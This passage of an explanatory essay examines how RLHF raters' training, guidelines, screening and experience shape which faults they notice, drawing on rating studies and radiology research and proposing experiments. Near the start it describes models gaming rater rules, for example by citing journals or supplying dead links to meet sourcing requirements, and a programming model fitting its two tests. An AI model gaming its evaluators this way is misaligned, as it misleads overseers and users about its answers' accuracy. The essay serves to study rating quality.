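Learning and habituation both change what raters notice, but raters can notice a fault and still reward the answer because they were told to prioritize something else. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data. Under that rule, a conscientious rater with a year's practice might knowingly choose the less accurate answer.

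On this view, training mostly teaches raters to apply the same rules in the same way, so their choices and their mistakes become more alike. If the rules don't cover a fault, the whole team lets it through, and a model can score well by meeting the written requirements while keeping the fault. Suppose the guidelines ask for a friendly, complete answer backed by evidence. The wrong egg answer, with its four weeks and its 97.3%, meets all three requirements. If the developer adds a rule that every figure needs a source, the model can learn to name a journal. If the source needs a link, the model can learn to supply a dead one, which only raters who click on it will notice.

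The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained adapted to its two simple tests in much the same way. People with a written checklist can adapt in ways that two fixed tests can't, so this result only suggests what might happen with human raters.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose five raters judge the same pairs of answers, and each picks the wrong answer 30% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%. The chance is 2.8% for exactly four and 0.2% for all five, so the majority is wrong on about 16% of pairs.

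Now suppose the five raters share a blind spot that covers 30% of the pairs and are right about everything else. They all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also wrong on 30%. The table adds a team between these two, with a shared blind spot on 20% of pairs and independent mistakes on an eighth of the rest.

| Team | Each rater is wrong on | Two raters agree on | Majority of 5 is wrong on | Majority of 25 is wrong on |
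|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 30% | 58% | 16% | 2% |
| Partly shared mistakes | 30% | 83% | 21% | 20% |
| One shared blind spot | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

All these raters are equally accurate, but the team whose mistakes do the most damage has the highest agreement rate. Hiring more raters helps the first team a great deal but doesn't help the third.

Training can make every rater more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose five raters each err on 30% of pairs, independently of one another. Their majority vote is then wrong on 16% of pairs. If a course cuts each rater's error rate to 20%, but the remaining mistakes all come from the same gap in the course, the raters err on the same pairs and their majority vote is wrong on 20%.

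When only one person judges each comparison, as with most of InstructGPT's, there is no majority vote to correct individual mistakes. The reward model has a similar effect because it learns from many similar comparisons. Like a majority vote, it can average out scattered mistakes but not mistakes that many raters share.

The arithmetic means that a mistake in the guidelines does far more harm than a mistake by one rater. This is not an argument against written rules, because when everyone follows them, everyone also applies what they get right.

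### Choosing raters who agree

Screening can select raters who share the researchers' mistaken beliefs, even before training starts. In a hypothetical test, candidates judge 20 pairs of answers and need about 75% agreement with the researchers, as in InstructGPT's screening, but the researchers are wrong about four of the pairs. One candidate shares the researchers' mistaken beliefs about those four and misjudges 10% of the others. A second candidate, without those beliefs, misjudges 10% of all the pairs. On average, the first agrees with the researchers 92% of the time but is right only 72% of the time, while the second agrees 74% of the time and is right 90% of the time. The test would tend to keep the first candidate and reject the second.

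If the researchers were wrong about only one of the 20 pairs, both candidates would normally pass, with agreement of about 91% and 86%. The danger therefore depends on how accurate the answer key is, and is greatest where the researchers were guessing too.

Selecting consistent raters has a related weakness, because a rater who always interprets a criterion in a way the developer didn't intend will pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the harm ratings they analysed, the more consistent half of raters rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore raise the harm ratings, but the researchers leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

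Some researchers also select items by agreement. For *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots know when to apply a user's stored preferences, three people labelled each case and the researchers kept only the unanimous ones, which left out borderline questions of style. That makes a cleaner test of a chatbot, but a screening test for raters built the same way would reveal little about how they handle close calls.

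### The same task under different instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition | 72.5% |
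| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |

The short definition had no measurable effect, and the people who received it seemed to rely on their personal views. Detailed guidelines produced a large change in one session, without long training.

However, this experiment measured agreement. Its task also suits guidelines unusually well, because a company that writes its own hate speech policy decides which labels are correct. A guideline cannot settle a factual question, such as how long boiled eggs keep. Röttger and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to collect raters' own views or to have raters apply one fixed standard. They object to leaving the choice open, because the resulting data suits neither purpose.

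*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of training and wording separately. Participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game and chose the better one. The vehicle gained points for events such as reaching its destination and lost them for moving. A person could judge a route by the total points it scored or by how close it came to the best possible play. These standards can conflict, for instance when a vehicle collects a coin but turns away from a much larger prize.

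The researchers taught one standard to ten people and the other to another ten, using worked examples and feedback. Both groups followed their standard more closely than ten people who had learned only the game. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants, who learned a standard in one game and judged a different game. Only the standard of adding up points carried over. The researchers suspect that the other, harder standard tired people out, though people also leaned towards it without training, which left less room for change.

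Rewording the question had a weaker effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made people slightly more likely to choose by adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no clear difference. In a version of the game with random events, one new wording significantly moved people towards a standard the researchers had not intended. The wording of a question can therefore change what raters reward, but its writer may not be able to predict how. These results suggest that teaching a rule works better than merely stating it, which brings the guidelines view closer to the view that raters learn.

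An experiment on chatbot answers points in the same direction. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave raters questions, such as "Is coffee good for you?", that left out important details. Some raters also saw facts about the imagined user, such as having high blood pressure. These raters checked whether each answer addressed each fact before choosing one answer overall.

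When judging the same answers, people with this extra information agreed with each other 3 to 5 percentage points more often, a rise that could be due to chance. Agreement among AI judges rose by 8 to 11 points. Both people and AI judges gave fewer reasons based on style, length or tone. The AI judges' verdict on which model was better flipped for all three pairs of models, while the human verdict on the same answers didn't flip for any. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges systematically check whether an answer meets each stated need. If so, a checklist may be easier to exploit when a model applies it than when a person does. But the raters got new information as well as a new procedure, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

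Concrete instructions may also be easier to follow than abstract ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people in the PRISM dataset said they valued with what they rewarded. On average, their stated priorities had almost no relation to how they rewarded the measurable text features chosen to represent those priorities. Their requests about length, however, matched the weight they gave to length. The analysis did not vary the instructions, but it gives developers reason to doubt that everyone will apply "be truthful" in the same way.

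### What raters learn from the examples

Guidelines usually include examples, and raters may copy features of them that the developer never meant to teach. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets of test questions, most of which were written by paid workers. In each set of instructions, they looked for the most common word pattern in the examples, such as "How long did". On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the questions workers then wrote.

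The researchers also tested the effect of the examples by having ten participants write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with or without the examples. For the first dataset, 68% of the questions written with examples used the common pattern, compared with 38% of those written without. For the second, the figures were 32% and 8%. The test was small, and choosing between answers may be less open to imitation than writing questions. Still, Anthropic's and Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, so the examples they were given could have narrowed the range of faults they saw.

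The copied patterns also affected models. The researchers trained smaller models only on questions that used the common pattern. These models scored 55.9 on average on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. For larger models, the averages were 54.5 and 50.0.

Using more examples did not reliably solve the problem. Parmar and colleagues suggest varying them, perhaps by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. This would also make preference raters' errors less likely to coincide, because only some raters would see an example that contained a mistake, like the miscalculated flight distance in Anthropic's longer instructions.

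### Showing raters what an agent can do

Instructions can also change what raters believe about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate why this matters with a car that can take either a quick road along a cliff or a slower road well away from it. A rater who assumes the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If the car then learns to take that road but steers badly, it may go over the edge.

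In their experiment, one group first watched a simulated car overtake safely and obey the traffic laws. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other left more room for error. After filtering out inattentive participants, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only the choices that participants were extremely confident about.

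People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driver. The difference was small but unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.015). Neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, but the experiment tested only the videos. It also didn't establish that either video made people better judges. The crash may only have made them more cautious, which would be a change in criterion. Dandekar and colleagues also warn that unrepresentative clips could manipulate raters, for example by hiding a system's failures.

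Anthropic warned raters in writing that its assistant had no internet access, but some may never have read the warning. The raters' preference for answers with dead links is therefore weak evidence that such warnings fail.

These experiments show at most that instructions change what people choose. None of them compared new raters with experienced ones, so they can't establish whether instructions matter more than experience.

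### What a rater is for

Whether shared judgment counts as success depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Under **extension**, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under **evidence**, they give the designers new information about the facts or about a community's views. Under **authority**, they help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

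Coyne suggests different questions for each role, and each calls for a different kind of training.

| Role | A question that suits it | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Practise on the designers' own choices and correct the rater's departures from them |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Choose people who know the subject and have them practise on verified answers |
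| Evidence about a community's views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Explain the question without suggesting an answer |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Explain the task, but don't correct the verdict |

A calibration round is therefore useful when raters are meant to apply the developer's judgment (extension), but harmful when they are meant to represent the public (authority), because it replaces the public's judgment with the developer's. When raters provide evidence about facts, the round helps if staff can show that an answer is wrong, but not if they only talk a rater out of a dissenting view.

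Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On that account, raters who reproduce all the researchers' judgments have done the job perfectly, even if they also reproduce the researchers' blind spots. But designers usually also want answers to be true. When they do, Coyne argues, they should choose raters who are good at finding the truth rather than raters who resemble them.

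Coyne's main evidence is Anthropic's 2022 data, because Bai and colleagues let the raters define the key terms and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne notes that the Slack discussions mixed the staff's judgment with the raters'. The core group of raters was also small, and many of the regulars could talk to one another, so their mistakes were probably less independent than one would expect from the size of the dataset.

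Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a sensible check when they are giving evidence about facts. The table of errors above shows when this check fails. Agreement is good evidence only if the raters reached the same answer independently, and raters who learned from the same page of examples may not have.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting preference judgments into parts. Whether to open with "Great question!" is a matter of style, which a developer can settle by extension, meaning that raters apply the developer's own judgment, while how long eggs keep is a matter of fact. If raters are asked only which answer is better, they can choose a charming answer despite a factual error. Separate questions would prevent that, but someone must still decide how much each part counts, as Meta did when it combined its helpfulness and safety scores.

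### When a written rule helps

Butenko (2025), in *An Annotator's Perspective*, describes a preference project at the University of Oslo in which raters compared 1,242 pairs of answers. They judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, and explained each choice. The raters worked through the annotation platform Mindrift, and the account appears on the website of Toloka, a data-labelling company.

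These raters were already experienced, but some struggled to judge whether an answer sounded natural, so the team added a warning about stock AI phrases such as "Certainly! Here's…". OpenAI's leaked Project Lily instructions likewise list flattery as something to look for. The best reply to the claim that guidelines merely standardise mistakes is that a written rule can draw everyone's attention to a fault that experienced people have missed or stopped noticing. However, Butenko does not report whether judgments improved after the change. Spotting "Certainly!" would also not help raters notice false claims, because the word only suggests that an AI wrote the answer.

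For those, the guidelines separately required raters to check the facts and provide sources. Such an instruction is of little use to raters who don't have time to follow it, and a typical comparison took 10 to 15 minutes, far longer than Anthropic's red-team raters could spend.

Even with that time, raters could not check every claim, and they skipped questions that needed university-level knowledge or would take more than half an hour. Skipping these questions keeps guesses out of the data, but the rule then gives no protection against errors in specialist answers, where a fluent mistake may be hardest to spot.

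Vague instructions do not prevent shared mistakes. Raters who must decide for themselves what "better" means may all use the same shortcut, such as favoring length or confidence. In the Oslo project, raters decided for themselves what mattered most for overall quality. Two raters could agree that an answer was false and still disagree about whether it was better, and only the separate truthfulness judgment would record that they both thought it was false.

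*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so the data doesn't show which rule led to which label. If raters noted the rule with each choice, a developer who found that a rater had rewarded a dead link could tell whether the rater had applied a bad rule or overlooked a good one.

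## How to tell learning from habituation in rating data

Researchers could test the three views by giving the same raters answers with known faults several times as they gain experience. The views predict different results.

| Question | If raters learn | If raters habituate | If guidelines matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does sensitivity rise with the number of items rated? | Yes | No, and it falls for faults they have seen often | Very little after onboarding |
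| Does the criterion move? | Not necessarily | Probably towards tolerance of the model's usual habits | Mainly when the rules change |
| What happens when the model changes? | Gains last if raters learned to check claims, but shrink if they learned one model's fault tells | Raters start noticing faults again if the new ones look different | Little, as long as the rules cover the new model's faults |
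| Which has the larger effect, new guidelines or months of service? | Service | Service | Guidelines |

More than one view can be right. A rater might get better at spotting false dates while growing used to invented links.

### The two formulas

Suppose raters mark each answer as flawed or sound. *H* is the share of flawed answers a rater flags, and *F* is the share of sound answers the same rater flags. The standard formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*), which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the decisions of language models, are:

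*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that some answers seem more suspicious to the rater than others, and that the rater flags any answer above a certain threshold of suspicion. Flawed answers seem more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means that the threshold is above the midpoint, so the rater needs more suspicion to flag an answer.

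| Rater | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Correct, if half the answers are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 1 | 0 | 69% |
| After six months, having learned | 0.84 | 0.16 | about 2 | 0 | 84% |
| After six months, only more tolerant | 0.50 | 0.16 | about 1 | about 0.5 | 67% |

False alarms fall from 31% to 16% in both cases, so that drop alone doesn't show whether the rater has learned anything. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The tolerant rater's accuracy drops by only two points, but this rater now misses half the flawed answers, up from 31%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives a similar warning about people who make decisions with AI help, because a system's recommendation can change how much evidence they require.

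General tolerance lowers the hit rate for every kind of fault, whereas habituation should mostly lower it for familiar ones. Researchers therefore need a separate *H* for each kind of fault. If a rater's *H* fell from 0.69 to 0.50 for dead links but stayed at 0.69 for an unfamiliar fault, and *F* stayed at 0.31, the rater's sensitivity to dead links would have halved. That would be much better evidence of habituation than the third row of the table.

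If a rater compares two answers that differ only in that one has a fault, and picks the one that seems less suspicious, the standard model predicts a correct choice 76% of the time at a *d′* of 1 and 92% at a *d′* of 2. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the answer without the fault about 1.2 points higher at a *d′* of 1 and 2.5 points higher at a *d′* of 2.

### What the formulas reveal about radiologists

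Radiologists also look for rare faults in long series of similar items, and researchers often know the right answers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms from Norway's breast-screening programme. They estimated that between the tenth and the 300th image in a sitting, the share of cancers that radiologists flagged fell from 88.6% to 82.4%, and the share of healthy women they flagged fell from 5.2% to 3.2%.

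The formulas give a *d′* of about 2.8 at both points, while *c* rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. The radiologists had become more reluctant to flag anything, but were about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The figures exclude cancers that both of a woman's radiologists missed, and they cover a single sitting, so they can't show the effect of years of experience.

Fewer false alarms can also accompany better judgment. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Those who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of cancers and wrongly flagged 34% of healthy women, while the others caught 84% and wrongly flagged 44%. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.4 for the routine readers and 1.2 for the others. However, better radiologists may have been more likely to take up routine mammogram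 reading.

Catching more faults isn't proof of learning either. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that after training with immediate feedback, radiologists caught more cancers but also recalled more healthy women. One overall measure of accuracy fell by 5.4%, while another, which counts whether radiologists located the abnormality, rose by 11%. The two sessions used different sets of mammograms, so some of the change may have come from the images.

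### Why existing rating data mislead

Models usually improve while their raters gain experience. Suppose a rater's *d′* rises from 1 to 1.5 for an old model's faults but is only 0.8 for a new model's subtler faults. A developer who looked only at current work would see *d′* fall from 1 to 0.8 and might blame habituation, even though the rater had improved. Llama 2's raters grew less sure over the weekly batches, but the models, prompts and team were also changing.

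Departures can make a team look as if it is learning. If half of 100 raters are right 60% of the time and the other half 80%, the average is 70%. When 40 of the weaker raters leave, the average rises to 77%, though no one has improved. Selective hiring can have a similar effect. Many European airports test applicants' visual abilities, so *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* says that differences between professional screeners and students could come from selection as well as training.

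Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, avoided this problem by following individual workers. They analysed about nine million pieces of work done on Mechanical Turk over periods of three to nine months, focusing on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Average accuracy barely changed between the start and end of a person's work. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. The checkers also became about 25% faster.

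In a follow-up experiment, the researchers randomly assigned workers a minimum accuracy of 70% or 96% on hidden test items. The higher minimum did not make workers significantly more accurate, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their scores, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. A worker's first five tasks predicted their final accuracy with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 for a guess based on the average of all workers.

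This is good evidence that months of repetition don't necessarily make people better or worse. But checking whether "the zebras have stripes" describes a picture is much easier than finding a false claim in a fluent answer, and leaves less room for improvement. Also, about 7% of the people describing images drifted into generic phrases true of almost any picture, a decline that accuracy scores didn't reflect.

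Changes to the task can also look like changes in the raters. Markiewicz and colleagues compared people's labels before and after two weeks of practice, but they also held a session to answer questions after the first round. No group attended the session without doing the practice, so they couldn't separate the two effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for sudden shifts in ratings around the dates of new guidelines, model versions or supplier policies. This helps identify a change in the rules, but a gradual change in raters is harder to separate from a gradual change in the model.

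### A study that separated learning from staying on

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) offers a useful model for handling departures. Mechanical Turk workers held 14-turn conversations with chatbots, tried to provoke unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people later checked the labels.

People who did more of these tasks provoked more unsafe replies. They may have learned from practice, or people who were good at the tasks may have been more likely to continue. To test the second explanation, the researchers looked only at each person's first conversation, before practice could have helped. People who went on to do more tasks were already more successful in that conversation.

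To estimate the effect of practice, the researchers used a statistical model that included how many conversations a person had completed so far and how many they eventually completed. The eventual total adjusts for persistent people being better from the start. The model also accounted for the chatbot, the point in the conversation and the version of the instructions.

With those factors held constant, each additional conversation raised the odds that a later checker would call a reply unsafe by about 4%, so ten more would raise them by about 49%. New instructions, which told workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity, raised the odds by about 21%, roughly as much as five more conversations would. This is a rare direct comparison between instructions and experience, but the new instructions replaced the old ones, so other changes made around the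 same time could have contributed.

The new instructions also doubled the odds that the workers themselves would mark a reply as unsafe. This effect is much larger than the later checkers' 21%, so the instructions may have changed what workers were willing to call unsafe as well as what the chatbots wrote.

These figures concern provoking bad replies, so they can't show how quickly raters learn to judge answers. But a developer could study that with the same analysis by replacing "provoked an unsafe reply" with "flagged a flawed test item". The total number of tasks is only a rough measure of initial ability, and it would not fully correct for raters who left because their judgment was getting worse.

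### A better experiment

A sound design would start with a fixed set of seeded items, mixed unannounced into ordinary work. Half would contain known faults of several kinds. The rest would have no faults, but some would include suspicious-looking details, such as a surprising but true statistic or an unusual link that works. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside errors when testing people who check AI-assisted work, because a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion.

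The seeded items also have to look real. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airport screeners can recognise some inserted test images as artificial, and others show weapons in places no terrorist would choose. Checked errors from real models would be safer to use than errors invented by researchers.

No rater should see the same item twice, because they might remember it. Researchers could divide the items into several sets and randomly choose which one each rater gets at each test, so that a harder set would not systematically favour new or experienced raters. Items should also appear at random times during a shift. In the image-labelling data used by *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session of 200 images, so researchers who always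 test late in the day could mistake tiredness for habituation.

Tests also need enough items to measure change in a single rater. With 20 flawed and 20 sound items at each test, an apparent rise in one rater's *d′* from 1 to 2 would have a margin of error of about ±1.2. With 100 of each, the margin would be just under ±0.6. Smaller tests are enough for comparing groups of raters. If a rater catches every flawed item, *z*(*H*) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of flawed items, so a perfect score on 20 items counts as 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976.

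**Staggered starting dates** separate the effects of a rater's experience from those of changes in the model. The developer would accept all the raters at once, test them, and randomly assign them to start now, in three months or in six. In month six, the groups would have six months of experience, three months and none, but all would work with the same model and guidelines. Researchers should pay people who quit to take the remaining tests, or at least compare their earlier scores with those of people who stayed.

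**Testing raters on old and new models** would show what they had learned. Each test would include answers from the model the experienced raters started with, the current model, and another developer's model that no rater had seen. If experienced raters beat newcomers only on the two familiar models, they had probably learned to spot signs of those models' faults. If they also did better on the unfamiliar model, they had learned something more general, such as which claims to check.

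**Random assignment to feedback** would test whether raters can learn from exposure alone. Milička and colleagues used this method to study how people detect machine-written text, and only those who were told the right answers improved. In a rating study, all raters would see the same extra practice items, but only half would be told which faults they had missed and which sound answers they had wrongly flagged. The seeded test items would come without feedback and be equally common in both groups, because Becker and colleagues found that adding targets can itself make people better at finding them.

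The developer could test the last view by giving some new raters the complete guidelines and worked examples, and others a short page like those used in many laboratory studies. If the fully briefed newcomers matched raters with six months' experience in their first week, experience would have added little. The developer could also give half the experienced raters a new rule immediately and the other half three months later, then compare the rule's effect with that of six months' experience.

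For some pairs, after choosing the better answer, raters should say whether either answer contains a false claim. If a rater flags an answer's invented egg storage tests but still prefers that answer, practice at spotting faults won't help, though a clearer rule about how much false claims should count might. Only a randomly chosen group of raters should get the question, because it could make them more careful about facts.

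### What outsiders can do without a developer

A university could run most of this experiment with openly available models. A person who spent a minute and a half on each comparison and worked ten hours a week would complete 4,800 comparisons in 12 weeks, about as many as Anthropic's busiest helpfulness raters probably made. Sixty people would do 7,200 hours of paid work, roughly seven times the judging time in the debate study by Khan and colleagues. Researchers could control the starting dates, models, feedback and guidelines, but they couldn't easily reproduce several years of rating work or the risk of losing a regular job.

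Small projects can include some of the checks. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" in random order, with 80 repeated items hidden among them. One of the two labelled 5.6% of the 2026 examples as annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, labelled on a different day. That rate was steady within each batch, so the change looks more like a jump between days than a gradual effect of practice.

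Public datasets help show how much ratings vary for reasons other than experience. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who gave the same neutral reply about Kanye West a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. A researcher needs to know how common such swings are before treating a change after six months as an effect of experience. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably identify raters and usually lack records of their workload, breaks and earlier tasks.

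Only developers and their suppliers can connect those records with years of commercial ratings. They could start with old comparisons in which only one answer contained a dead link, and check web archives to see whether the page had ever existed. For each choice, they would need the rater's identity, how many comparisons the rater had already made, the model version and the guidelines in force. If raters chose answers with invented links more often as they gained experience, while newcomers judging the same model's answers in the same weeks did not, habituation would be a likely explanation.
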